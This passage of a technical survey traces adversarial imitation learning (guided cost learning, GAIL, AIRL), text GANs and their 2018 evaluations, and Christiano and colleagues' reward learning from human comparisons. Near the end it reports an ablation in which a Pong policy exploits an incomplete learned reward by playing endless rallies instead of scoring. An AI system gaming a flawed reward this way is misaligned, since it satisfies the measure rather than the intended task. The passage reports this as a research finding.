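Setting its derivative with respect to $Z$ to zero gives $Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{-c_\theta}/\tilde\mu]$. The derivative with respect to the cost parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\nabla_\theta c_\theta] - \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{e^{-c_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta}{\tilde\mu}\right]$$

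The first term is an average over the expert's trajectories, and the second estimates the same average under the model, as in the taxi example. Three facts therefore establish the equivalence:

1. The value of $Z$ that minimizes the discriminator's loss is the sampling estimate of the partition function that guided cost learning uses.
2. At that value, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the cost parameters equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective.
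3. The generator's loss equals the policy's loss in guided cost learning, plus a constant.

In the three-output example from the GAN section, the ordinary discriminator gave the common output A the lowest score because the generator produced it too often. Adding the generator's known log density, $\log q$, to the optimal logits removes the generator's influence and leaves the logarithms of the data probabilities. The costs are the negatives of these logarithms: 0.69 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.61 for C. They stay the same as the generator improves, even once it matches the data and $D$ is 0.5 for every output. Finn and colleagues thought this independence might make training considerably more stable.

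### Covering the data or staying realistic

If the generator's density is known, one could train the generator by maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training may still do better when the generator is too limited to represent the data.

Suppose half of the boats in a set of demonstrations pass a rock 5 meters to its left and half pass 5 meters to its right, with a standard deviation of 1 meter in each group. A policy that can represent only a single bell curve maximizes likelihood by covering both groups, with the curve centered on the rock and a standard deviation of 5.1 meters. Its most probable course runs straight into the rock, which no demonstrator would do. With an optimal discriminator, the adversarial loss above equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, the divergence that penalizes omissions only lightly. The same policy minimizes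 this loss by matching one group and leaving out the other.

Adversarial training makes the policy less varied but keeps its behavior realistic. This argument holds only if the cost function is more flexible than the generator, because the cost function is itself fitted by likelihood and would otherwise blur the two groups too. Finn and colleagues consider this easy to arrange, because a network that scores outputs is generally easier to design than an equally flexible one that produces them. The method adds a second training problem, which is full reinforcement learning when the outputs are behavior.

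The argument also applies to language models, and Finn and colleagues mention language as a possible application. Their paper has no experiments, and its evidence came from earlier work in robotics, where inverse reinforcement learning had imitated behavior that behavioral cloning could not. When Fu and colleagues tested the GAN version of guided cost learning a year later, it failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks. On a simulated four-legged "ant," it scored 461, compared with the expert's 1,538. They found that a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits easily.

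### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why one should recover a cost function if the goal is a policy. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure (how often it encounters each state-action pair) is close to the expert's. The penalty on the cost function determines the measure of closeness. One choice of penalty gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a GAN discriminator can estimate.

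The resulting algorithm, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state–action pairs.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Treat the discriminator's output as a reward and update the policy by a policy gradient method that limits how far each step can move it.

If $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the expert, the reward is $-\log(1-D)$. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way around.) A pair with $D = 0.1$ gets a reward of 0.11, and one with $D = 0.9$ gets 2.30. GAIL has no model of the physics that connects an action to its consequences, so it can't send gradients back through them as an image GAN does through pixels. It uses only the discriminator's scores, adding up those that follow each action. To reduce noise, Ho and Ermon also fitted a value function, so GAIL trains two kinds of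 critic, the discriminator and the value function used in actor-critic methods.

They tested it on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a 17-control humanoid run. The experts were policies trained on each task's true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state–action pairs, and the number of demonstrations ranged from 1 to 10 on the three classic tasks, 4 to 25 on most of the others and 80 to 240 for the humanoid. The table gives average scores for seven of the tasks, using the smallest set of demonstrations for each.

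| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Behavioral cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 19 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

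Behavioral cloning improved with more data. On HalfCheetah it reached a score of 3,719 with 25 demonstrations, but on the humanoid it got only 59% of the expert's score even with 240. It did beat GAIL on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, with both 4 and 18 demonstrations. With 4, GAIL's average was worse than a random policy's, though its results varied enormously.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a great deal of interaction with the environment, while behavioral cloning needs no interaction. On the humanoid, GAIL trained for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state–action pairs, or 75 million pairs, while the 80 demonstrations contained about 4,000. Ho and Ermon report that this amount of interaction is comparable to what the experts needed to learn from the true reward. The demonstrations came from trained policies rather than people, which made them unusually clean, so these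 tests don't show how GAIL handles inconsistent human experts.

### Why GAIL discards its discriminator

At the end of training, GAIL keeps the policy and discards the discriminator. Finn and colleagues explain that GAIL's policy also optimizes a maximum-entropy cost, but this cost stays implicit in an ordinary discriminator and can't be recovered from it. If GAIL succeeds completely, its discriminator ends at 0.5 everywhere, like any GAN discriminator, and a new policy trained with its output as the reward would learn nothing.

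*Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) shows that a generator that matches the data exactly will keep matching it only if the discriminator scores all outputs equally. If the discriminator still scores some outputs above others, the generator moves toward those outputs and no longer matches the data, because the discriminator is its only training signal. To preserve the discriminator's information, something else has to counteract this movement.

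Dai and colleagues use the generator's entropy. The discriminator pushes the generator toward the most common outputs while the entropy term pushes it toward variety, and the two effects cancel when the generator matches the data. The optimal cost is then $-\log p(x)$ plus a constant, as in the version by Finn and colleagues. Adding an entropy bonus to the original GAN objective isn't enough to achieve this, so the discriminator's objective has to change as well. The theory still leaves the costs of outputs that never occur in the data largely undetermined. It guarantees only that these costs are no lower than the formula gives, so a policy that produces such outputs depends on how the network extrapolates.

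In practice, training stops before the discriminator becomes perfectly flat, but the learned reward is still hard to reuse. Fu and colleagues observed that such a reward tends to explain behavior only near the current policy. Once the policy stops making an early mistake, the discriminator no longer receives examples of it and may stop penalizing it, even though a new policy trained on that reward would start out making the same mistake.

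They partly remedied this by training the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. Reinforcement learning has long used such replay buffers, and Pfau and Vinyals include them in their comparison of tricks for stabilizing GANs and actor-critic methods. Several of these tricks carry over in principle. For example, actor-critic methods reward entropy to keep the policy exploring, and GANs need something similar to prevent mode collapse. But when Pfau and Vinyals gave GANs a replay buffer of old generated samples, they couldn't get correct samples even for simple distributions.

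### Recovering a reward that transfers

A reward is worth recovering if it can train a policy in situations the expert never faced. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) found that a reward can explain the expert's behavior perfectly and still fail to do this.

The difficulty comes from reward shaping. One can give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ into

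$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. A bonus for entering a state is canceled when the policy leaves it, so the best behavior stays the same. Optimal demonstrations therefore can't show which of these rewards the expert had.

Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From the start, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. The reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best policy always chooses a. A shaped reward that instead gives +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same behavior. If the destinations are then swapped so that a leads to B and b leads to A, a new policy trained on the original reward learns to choose b. A policy trained on the shaped reward still chooses a, and receives −1 under the original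 reward on every trip.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) keeps the known policy density in the discriminator, but judges single steps instead of whole trajectories and splits the learned part in two:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the reward to keep, and $h$ absorbs the shaping. If $f$ were an unrestricted function of state and action, its optimum would be the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, which only rewards copying the expert. Fu and colleagues prove that when $f$ is split into $g$ and $h$, the optimal discriminator has $g$ equal to the true reward and $h$ equal to the expert's value function, each up to a constant. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, a true reward that depends only on the state, and a condition on how the states connect.

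Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In a maze whose wall had moved, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the new policy to the goal. The alternatives favored the old path, which the wall now blocked. In the other test, a simulated ant had learned to run on four legs before they shrank and disabled its front two. With a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and GAIL's policy from before the change scored −59.

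The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL has no reward to retrain on, so its policy was used unchanged on the new body. The GAN version of guided cost learning is a better control because it was retrained. It still scored about −44, although it had also done badly before the change. When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well from 50 demonstrations. In that setting, the state-only restriction could lower AIRL's score, as it did on HalfCheetah, from 1,840 to 892.

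Later work gives more support to this diagnosis than to any general solution. *oIRL* (2020) still describes learned rewards as heavily entangled with the environment they came from, though it says adversarial methods have had some success in reducing this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity for policies with an entropy term. In the three-state example, that means watching the expert both before and after the swap, since even a better discriminator would not be enough if it were trained only on the first environment.

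Even with varied demonstrations, the method relies on an assumption about how the expert's behavior follows from the reward. Under the maximum-entropy model, behavior becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat errors in this assumption as a separate problem from ambiguity, because the real relationship between what people want and what they do is complex. For example, if a taxi driver takes a slow street out of habit, the model attributes the choice to a preference for that street.

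## Adversarial training for text and why likelihood training beat it (2016–2020)

GAIL used its discriminator's scores as rewards because gradients couldn't pass through the physics of its environment. Researchers who tried to train GANs on text needed a similar workaround because gradients can't pass through the choice of a word either.

### Why the gradient stops at a sampled word

Suppose a language model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and samples "cat." If training raised the 0.6 to 0.61, the same random draw would still produce "cat," and the discriminator would return the same score. The derivative of the score with respect to the probability is therefore zero, so the language model learns nothing from it. The score does have a gradient with respect to the vector of numbers that represents "cat," but as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN*, a small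 step away from that vector probably doesn't lead to another word.

One way around this is a continuous relaxation, which passes the discriminator probabilities, such as a blend of 60% "cat" and 40% "dog," so that its gradient can flow back through the blend. But real sentences have exactly one word in each position, so the discriminator may learn to spot blends instead of bad writing. The alternative is a policy gradient, which needs only a score for each sampled text. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a choice between bias and variance. Relaxations give steadier gradients that are wrong on average, while REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, gives noisy gradients that are right on average.

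Researchers applied GANs to text to address a problem called exposure bias, the counterpart of compounding errors in behavioral cloning. A language model trained only on real text has to continue its own text when it generates, and that text may contain mistakes unlike anything in the training data. A GAN generator already continues its own text during training, so the conditions in training match those in use.

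### SeqGAN

SeqGAN treats the generator as a policy whose actions are words. Training runs as follows:

1. Train the generator on the dataset by maximum likelihood.
2. Sample texts from it and train a discriminator to tell them from real ones.
3. Sample new texts, use the discriminator's scores as rewards, and update the generator by policy gradient.
4. Retrain the discriminator on fresh samples, then return to step 3.

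The discriminator judges only finished sequences, but the generator needs to know which of its words helped. SeqGAN therefore estimates the value of an unfinished text $y_{1:t}$ by having the generator complete it $N$ times and averaging the scores:

$$Q(y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\left(y_{1:t},\, \tilde y^{(n)}_{t+1:T}\right)$$

Here $\tilde y^{(n)}_{t+1:T}$ is the $n$-th random completion. If five completions of "The cat sat" score 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the word "sat" gets their average, 0.3, as its reward. These Monte Carlo completions replace a value function.

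Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data. They used a randomly initialized recurrent network, the "oracle," as the true source of the data and trained each model on 10,000 of its sequences. Because the oracle can compute the probability of any sequence, they could score each model by the average negative log-likelihood of its samples under the oracle, where lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.31, likelihood training 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74. The result depended on the training schedule. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

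They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry whether each of 60 poems was written by a human. Twenty poems were real, 20 came from SeqGAN and 20 came from a likelihood-trained model. The experts judged 60% of the real poems to be human-written, compared with 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the likelihood-trained model's.

Neither test can detect a loss of variety. If $q$ is the generator's distribution and $p$ the oracle's, the oracle's grade is

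$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q)$$

A generator can lower this number by moving closer to the oracle's distribution or by reducing its own entropy $H(q)$. A generator that always outputs the oracle's single most probable sequence gets the best possible score. SeqGAN's training objective has a similar weakness because it consists only of the average discriminator score, without the entropy term that guided cost learning includes. Only retraining the discriminator discourages repetition.

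### Assigning credit to individual words

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to chatbots, with a discriminator that reads both the conversation and the reply. The paper illustrates the credit problem with the question "what's your name" and the machine's reply "I don't know." A single score for the reply penalizes all three words equally, although "I" is a good start and only "don't" and "know" should be penalized.

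They tried two remedies. The first was to generate five Monte Carlo completions for each prefix, which requires 100 sequences to score one 20-word reply. The second, which took less computation, was to train the discriminator on unfinished replies so that it could score prefixes directly. This made the discriminator less accurate, and completions worked better when there was time to generate them. Tuan and Lee (2018), in *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation*, modified the discriminator to score every prefix with much less computation and reported better results than with either remedy.

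In *MaskGAN* (2018), Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai gave the generator the smaller task of filling in blanks in a real sentence, so much of the text is correct from the start. The discriminator estimates the probability that each filled-in word is real. *Token Manipulation Generative Adversarial Network for Text Generation* (2020) describes the logarithm of that probability as the word's reward. A value function trained alongside the generator reduces the noise in its training signal.

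Training remained unstable even with better credit assignment. Li and colleagues found that even a pretrained generator broke down within a few hours if it learned from the discriminator alone. Once the discriminator could recognize every generated reply, the generator received low rewards for everything it tried. It had no example of a good reply to learn from and was very unlikely to find one by random sampling. They fixed this by alternating the adversarial updates with likelihood updates on human replies.

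After that fix, judges preferred the adversarial chatbot's reply in 62% of 200 comparisons with an earlier system, which used likelihood training and then reranked its candidate replies. They preferred the earlier system's reply in 18%. The same method brought no clear gain in preliminary translation experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps most when many different outputs are acceptable, as in conversation.

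### Fixed metrics as rewards

A parallel line of work trained text generators by policy gradient without a discriminator. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used existing evaluation metrics as the reward. One was BLEU, a translation metric that counts how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in reference texts. The method starts with likelihood training, then applies the policy gradient to the end of each sequence and gradually extends it toward the beginning.

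*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) simplified the baseline. The model writes one caption by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word, and the second caption's score is the baseline. If the sampled caption scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.7, the sampled words receive a reward of +0.2. Like the later group relative policy optimization, this method needs no value function.

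These methods established the recipe of pretraining a language model by likelihood, then using a policy gradient to raise a score for the whole output. The recipe outlasted the use of metrics as the score. Unlike a discriminator, a metric can't fall behind the generator or collapse during training, but it can be a poor measure of open-ended text. When Yu and colleagues replaced SeqGAN's discriminator with BLEU, the oracle score was 8.95, only slightly better than with likelihood training.

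Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) give a clearer example in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*. One of their GANs wrote sentences such as "a little girl is wearing dogss" and got a BLEU score of 0.197, close to the 0.204 of a language model that wrote mostly sensible sentences. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues likewise found that a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 20.67 on BLEU, compared with 20.73 for real news text, although its sentences made little sense. Many early papers on text GANs had used BLEU to report progress.

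### The evaluations of 2018

Semeniuta and colleagues compared GANs with an ordinary language model under equal conditions. They gave the methods 100 trials each to find good settings, then retrained the best version of each seven times, because a lucky run can make an unstable method look good. The training data was about 600,000 short English sentences. Human raters scored 200 samples per model for grammar and clarity, on a scale where real sentences averaged 4.27 out of 5.

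The table includes two automatic measures, and lower is better for both. The language model score measures the quality of generated sentences by how well a model trained on real text predicts them. The reverse score measures how well a model trained on generated sentences predicts real ones, and it is higher if the generator left out much of the variety in the data.

| Model | Human rating | Language model score | Reverse score |
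|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-trained language model | 3.37 | 28.7 | 80.3 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 3.49 | 27.1 | 94.6 |
| SeqGAN, discriminator scores each prefix | 3.27 | 37.5 | 80.7 |
| SeqGAN, Monte Carlo completions | 2.78 | 61.7 | 106.6 |
| Continuous relaxation, recurrent generator | 1.40 | 221 | 2,273 |

The simplest SeqGAN wrote slightly better sentences than the language model but covered less of the data, and its lead in human ratings was within the variation between runs. Adding Monte Carlo completions, which the original SeqGAN used to address the credit problem, made every measure in the table worse. The relaxed model did worst by far, though it had no pretraining. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that neither the language model nor the simplest SeqGAN was convincingly better than the other, and that no other GAN convincingly beat the language model. The search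 for settings was more damaging to the case for GANs, because the best results on a measure combining quality and variety came from the lowest learning rate, which amounts to skipping the adversarial training.

*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) measured how well GANs predict held-out text. Some text GANs output samples but no probabilities, so Tevet and colleagues estimated the probability of each next character by sampling 2,000 times at every position. On text from Wikipedia, adversarial training worsened SeqGAN's score from 1.85 bits per character after pretraining to 1.99, equivalent to a drop in the typical probability of the correct character from 0.28 to 0.25. The best language models of the time scored 1.19 bits, and a GAN without pretraining scored about 3.31.

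This test favors likelihood training, which optimizes the same quantity the test measures. The test also supplies the correct preceding characters at each step, so it can't show any benefit from reducing exposure bias. But Tevet and colleagues also found that SeqGAN's samples looked slightly worse after adversarial training.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) proposed comparing GANs with language models sampled at a range of temperatures. The temperature is a number that divides a language model's scores for the possible next words before they become probabilities. Lowering it makes the most likely words even more likely. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The text becomes more fluent and less varied, without any retraining. So if a GAN wrote better but more repetitive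 text than a language model, lowering the language model's temperature might have achieved the same result.

On SeqGAN's oracle test, this is what happened:

| Model | Oracle's grade (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

LeakGAN is a successor to SeqGAN whose generator receives the discriminator's internal features. The last model in the table has the best grade but is useless because it generates the same sequence every time.

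Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gave a curve for each model. They built their own GAN from the best published techniques and tuned it over 300 trials, while the likelihood-trained model got a sixth as many. The likelihood-trained model still beat every GAN trained by reinforcement learning at every level of diversity, on both artificial data and news. On the news data, at a temperature of 0.8, it scored 0.32 on BLEU and 0.41 on self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's own sentences overlap. LeakGAN scored 0.27 and 0.51, so it was both less fluent and more repetitive.

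The best GANs that Caccia and colleagues trained had long pretraining and the smallest learning rate, as in the study by Semeniuta and colleagues. The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training. In *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019), Alihosseini and colleagues also found that likelihood training did best on combined measures of quality and diversity.

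### ScratchGAN

All the successful text GANs in these comparisons started from a likelihood-trained model, so the comparisons couldn't show what adversarial training can do alone. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a GAN called ScratchGAN without pretraining. Its discriminator reads a sentence word by word and gives each word a reward of $2D - 1$, which ranges from −1 to 1. They also used large batches of at least 512 sentences and regularized the discriminator to keep it from memorizing the training data.

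In ScratchGAN, larger batches helped the most, because averaging over more samples makes the policy gradient less noisy. Training never diverged or collapsed in 50 runs with different random seeds. The distance between the embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) of real and generated sentences was 0.015 for ScratchGAN and 0.084 for a version of SeqGAN without pretraining.

ScratchGAN did slightly better than the likelihood-trained model on the embedding distance, but it produced less varied text and was far worse at predicting held-out news, with a perplexity of 154 compared with 42. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the next word as hard to predict.) De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had selected ScratchGAN by the embedding distance and the likelihood-trained model by perplexity, so each model did better on the measure used to select it. Caccia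 and colleagues count the ScratchGAN experiments as support for likelihood training, which seems right for variety and local grammar but less clear for overall meaning.

### What a perfect discriminator would add

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from a discriminator here. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues repeat a result by Che and colleagues about a generator $q_\theta$ whose reward for each text is the density ratio $p(x)/q_\theta(x)$:

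$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)\right]$$

The left side is a policy gradient, and the right side is the gradient of likelihood training. An optimal discriminator's odds equal this ratio, so a generator that used those odds as its reward would, on average, make the same updates as likelihood training, but with far more noise. For example, if the generator produces a certain real sentence once in a million samples, policy-gradient training can reward that sentence only when it is sampled, and the reward must then be enormous. Likelihood training uses the sentence directly from the dataset.

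Any advantage must therefore come from a different reward or from useful errors by the discriminator. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues hope for useful errors. A discriminator that generalizes well could give a high score to a good sentence that isn't in the dataset, whereas the likelihood loss is computed only on sentences that are.

### Noise, weak discriminators and small models

ScratchGAN is the best evidence that noisy training caused many of the early failures, since its largest gain came from bigger batches and not from a new kind of discriminator. But stable training still didn't match likelihood training, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

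The discriminators also had faults. ScratchGAN's generator at first produced too few short and long sentences, and its discriminator didn't correct this until de Masson d'Autume and colleagues gave it the position of each word as an extra input. On small datasets, the discriminator quickly memorized the real texts. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to grade chatbots by how often their replies fooled it. Replies sampled at random from a likelihood-trained model fooled the classifier 37% of the time, compared with 10% for their best adversarial chatbot, even though the sampled replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. The classifier had trouble with them partly because they were so unpredictable.

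The models were also small by later standards. ScratchGAN's news data had 300,000 sentences and a vocabulary of 5,700 words, and its generator and discriminator were recurrent networks with 512 units per layer. Such a discriminator has to learn English from the same sentences it is trained to classify. The evaluations of 2018 and 2019 are therefore weak evidence about discriminators that start from a large pretrained language model.

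### Discriminators built on pretrained models

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, kept the discriminator and dropped the adversarial game. They froze a pretrained language model $P_{\mathrm{LM}}$ and trained a second network $E$ to correct it:

$$P(x) \propto P_{\mathrm{LM}}(x)\, e^{-E(x)}$$

The training method is noise-contrastive estimation, with the language model's own texts as the noise. Since $P_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is both the noise distribution and a factor of the combined model, it cancels out of the classifier's logit and leaves $-E(x)$ plus a constant. So training $E$ amounts to training an ordinary real-or-fake classifier, which can start from a pretrained model such as RoBERTa and read the whole text at once.

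To generate text, one samples many candidates from the language model and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. If three candidates have logits of 0, 1 and 2, their chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. Best-of-n would always pick the third, which loses more variety. Deng and colleagues reported that this method had lower perplexity than the language model alone and that human judges preferred its text. Because the generator never changes, the method avoids noisy policy gradients and the risk of collapse, but it needs many samples for every text it generates.

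Wu, Li and Yu (2020) returned to training the generator in *TextGAIL*. They suspected that earlier text GANs had failed because the discriminator's training signal was unreliable, so they used pretrained models, with GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa as the discriminator. They trained the generator with proximal policy optimization, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. They reported that the generated text was better and more diverse than with likelihood training. That fits their diagnosis, but they changed the models, the update rule and the discriminator's task together, so it's hard to tell how much the pretrained discriminator contributed.

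The discriminator was now trained to compare texts rather than classify each one on its own. It scored a real and a generated continuation of the same context, and training raised the real one's score relative to the generated one's. Reward models use the same form of loss, with a person's choice in place of the real-or-fake label.

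## From real-or-fake labels to human comparisons (2017)

Three years before TextGAIL, Christiano and colleagues trained a critic on people's choices between pairs of video clips. This training required no examples of the task done well, which mattered because they wanted to teach tasks that people can recognize but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot.

### Three processes running at once

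The method maintains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and updates them through three processes:

1. The policy acts in its environment and learns by reinforcement learning to maximize the reward model's predictions.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the policy's behavior and sends them to a person for comparison.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

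The processes run at the same time, so the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which work well with a changing reward. They also adjusted the entropy bonus for the simulated robots so that the policy would keep exploring as the reward changed.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. Contractors read a short description of the task, then chose the clip "in which better things happen," or answered "tie" or "can't tell." A typical answer took three to five seconds. A tie counted half for each clip, and the system discarded pairs marked "can't tell." With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which the time per answer began to grow in proportion to clip length.

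### The Bradley–Terry loss

The reward model assigns a reward to every time step, and a clip's score $R(c)$ is the sum over its steps. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip $c_1$ to clip $c_2$ is

$$\hat P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \frac{e^{R(c_1)}}{e^{R(c_1)} + e^{R(c_2)}} = \sigma\left(R(c_1) - R(c_2)\right)$$

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of paired comparisons in 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training minimizes the negative log-probability of the choices people made. If $c_w$ is the preferred clip and $c_l$ the other one, the loss is

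$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(R(c_w) - R(c_l)\right)\right]$$

Suppose two clips score 3 and 1. The model predicts that a person will choose the first with probability 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the person does and 2.13 if not. The gradient is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the person didn't make, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. The model therefore learns most when the person makes a choice to which it gave a low probability.

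People judge whole clips, but the reward model scores each step, using a single function trained to fit all their choices. It can therefore learn which moments matter, and the policy gets a reward at every step. Text GANs that gave one score per sentence lacked this help in assigning credit to individual words.

Christiano and colleagues made several changes to this basic version. One accounts for the careless mistakes people make even when one clip is obviously better. It treats 10% of answers as random, so the predicted probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma(R(c_1) - R(c_2)) + 0.05$. For a wrong answer on a pair whose scores differ by 10, this reduces the loss from 10 to about 3. Without the change, a few such answers could distort the model.

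They also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the normalized outputs. The ensemble also helps choose which clips to show people. The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the models' predictions differ most. If the three models give the first clip of a pair probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred, a person's answer provides more information than if all three gave 0.8.

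### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested how much a policy could learn from comparisons alone by using tasks with a known reward and hiding that reward from the policy. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, which a reward model could otherwise have learned to read. They also kept episodes from ending early, because an episode that stops when a robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. As a control, they used synthetic comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

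On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, though it was less stable. On most tasks, human answers were between half as useful and equally as useful as synthetic ones. They were clearly more useful for training the simulated four-legged ant, apparently because people were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

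With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The learned reward may be easier to learn from because it rewards behavior that usually comes before success. Christiano and colleagues also mention more ordinary explanations, such as a change in the scale of the rewards.

The seven Atari games were harder, and people answered 5,500 comparisons for each:

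- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or come close to training on the real score.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic comparisons eventually came near that level, but learning was slower. With human comparisons, the Qbert policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, the policies improved a great deal but never caught up.
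- On Enduro, a racing game, human comparisons beat the real score. A policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

The results with human comparisons come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little. For two of the robots, one of the researchers gave the feedback.

Christiano and colleagues also taught behavior for which no reward function existed. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot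 learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro policy learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviors themselves and judged the results by eye.

The method needed so little feedback that collecting it was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would save little.

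Choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. Comparisons worked much better than absolute scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot, but neither was consistently better on Atari. With single frames instead of clips, the reward model needed far more answers to do as well.

### Why the reward model needs new comparisons

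The most important ablation collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part. On Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The more likely cause is that the early clips contained too little information. Human error can't explain the result, because the ablations used synthetic comparisons. An untrained Pong player misses the ball often and rarely scores, so its clips mostly show the difference between losing a point and not losing one. If the reward model learns to give −1 for a miss and 0 for everything else, including a winning shot, an endless rally gets the highest possible total, and no comparison in the data corrects the error. If the comparisons include clips from the improved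 player, some of those clips will show it scoring, and the reward model can learn that scoring is better than continuing the rally.

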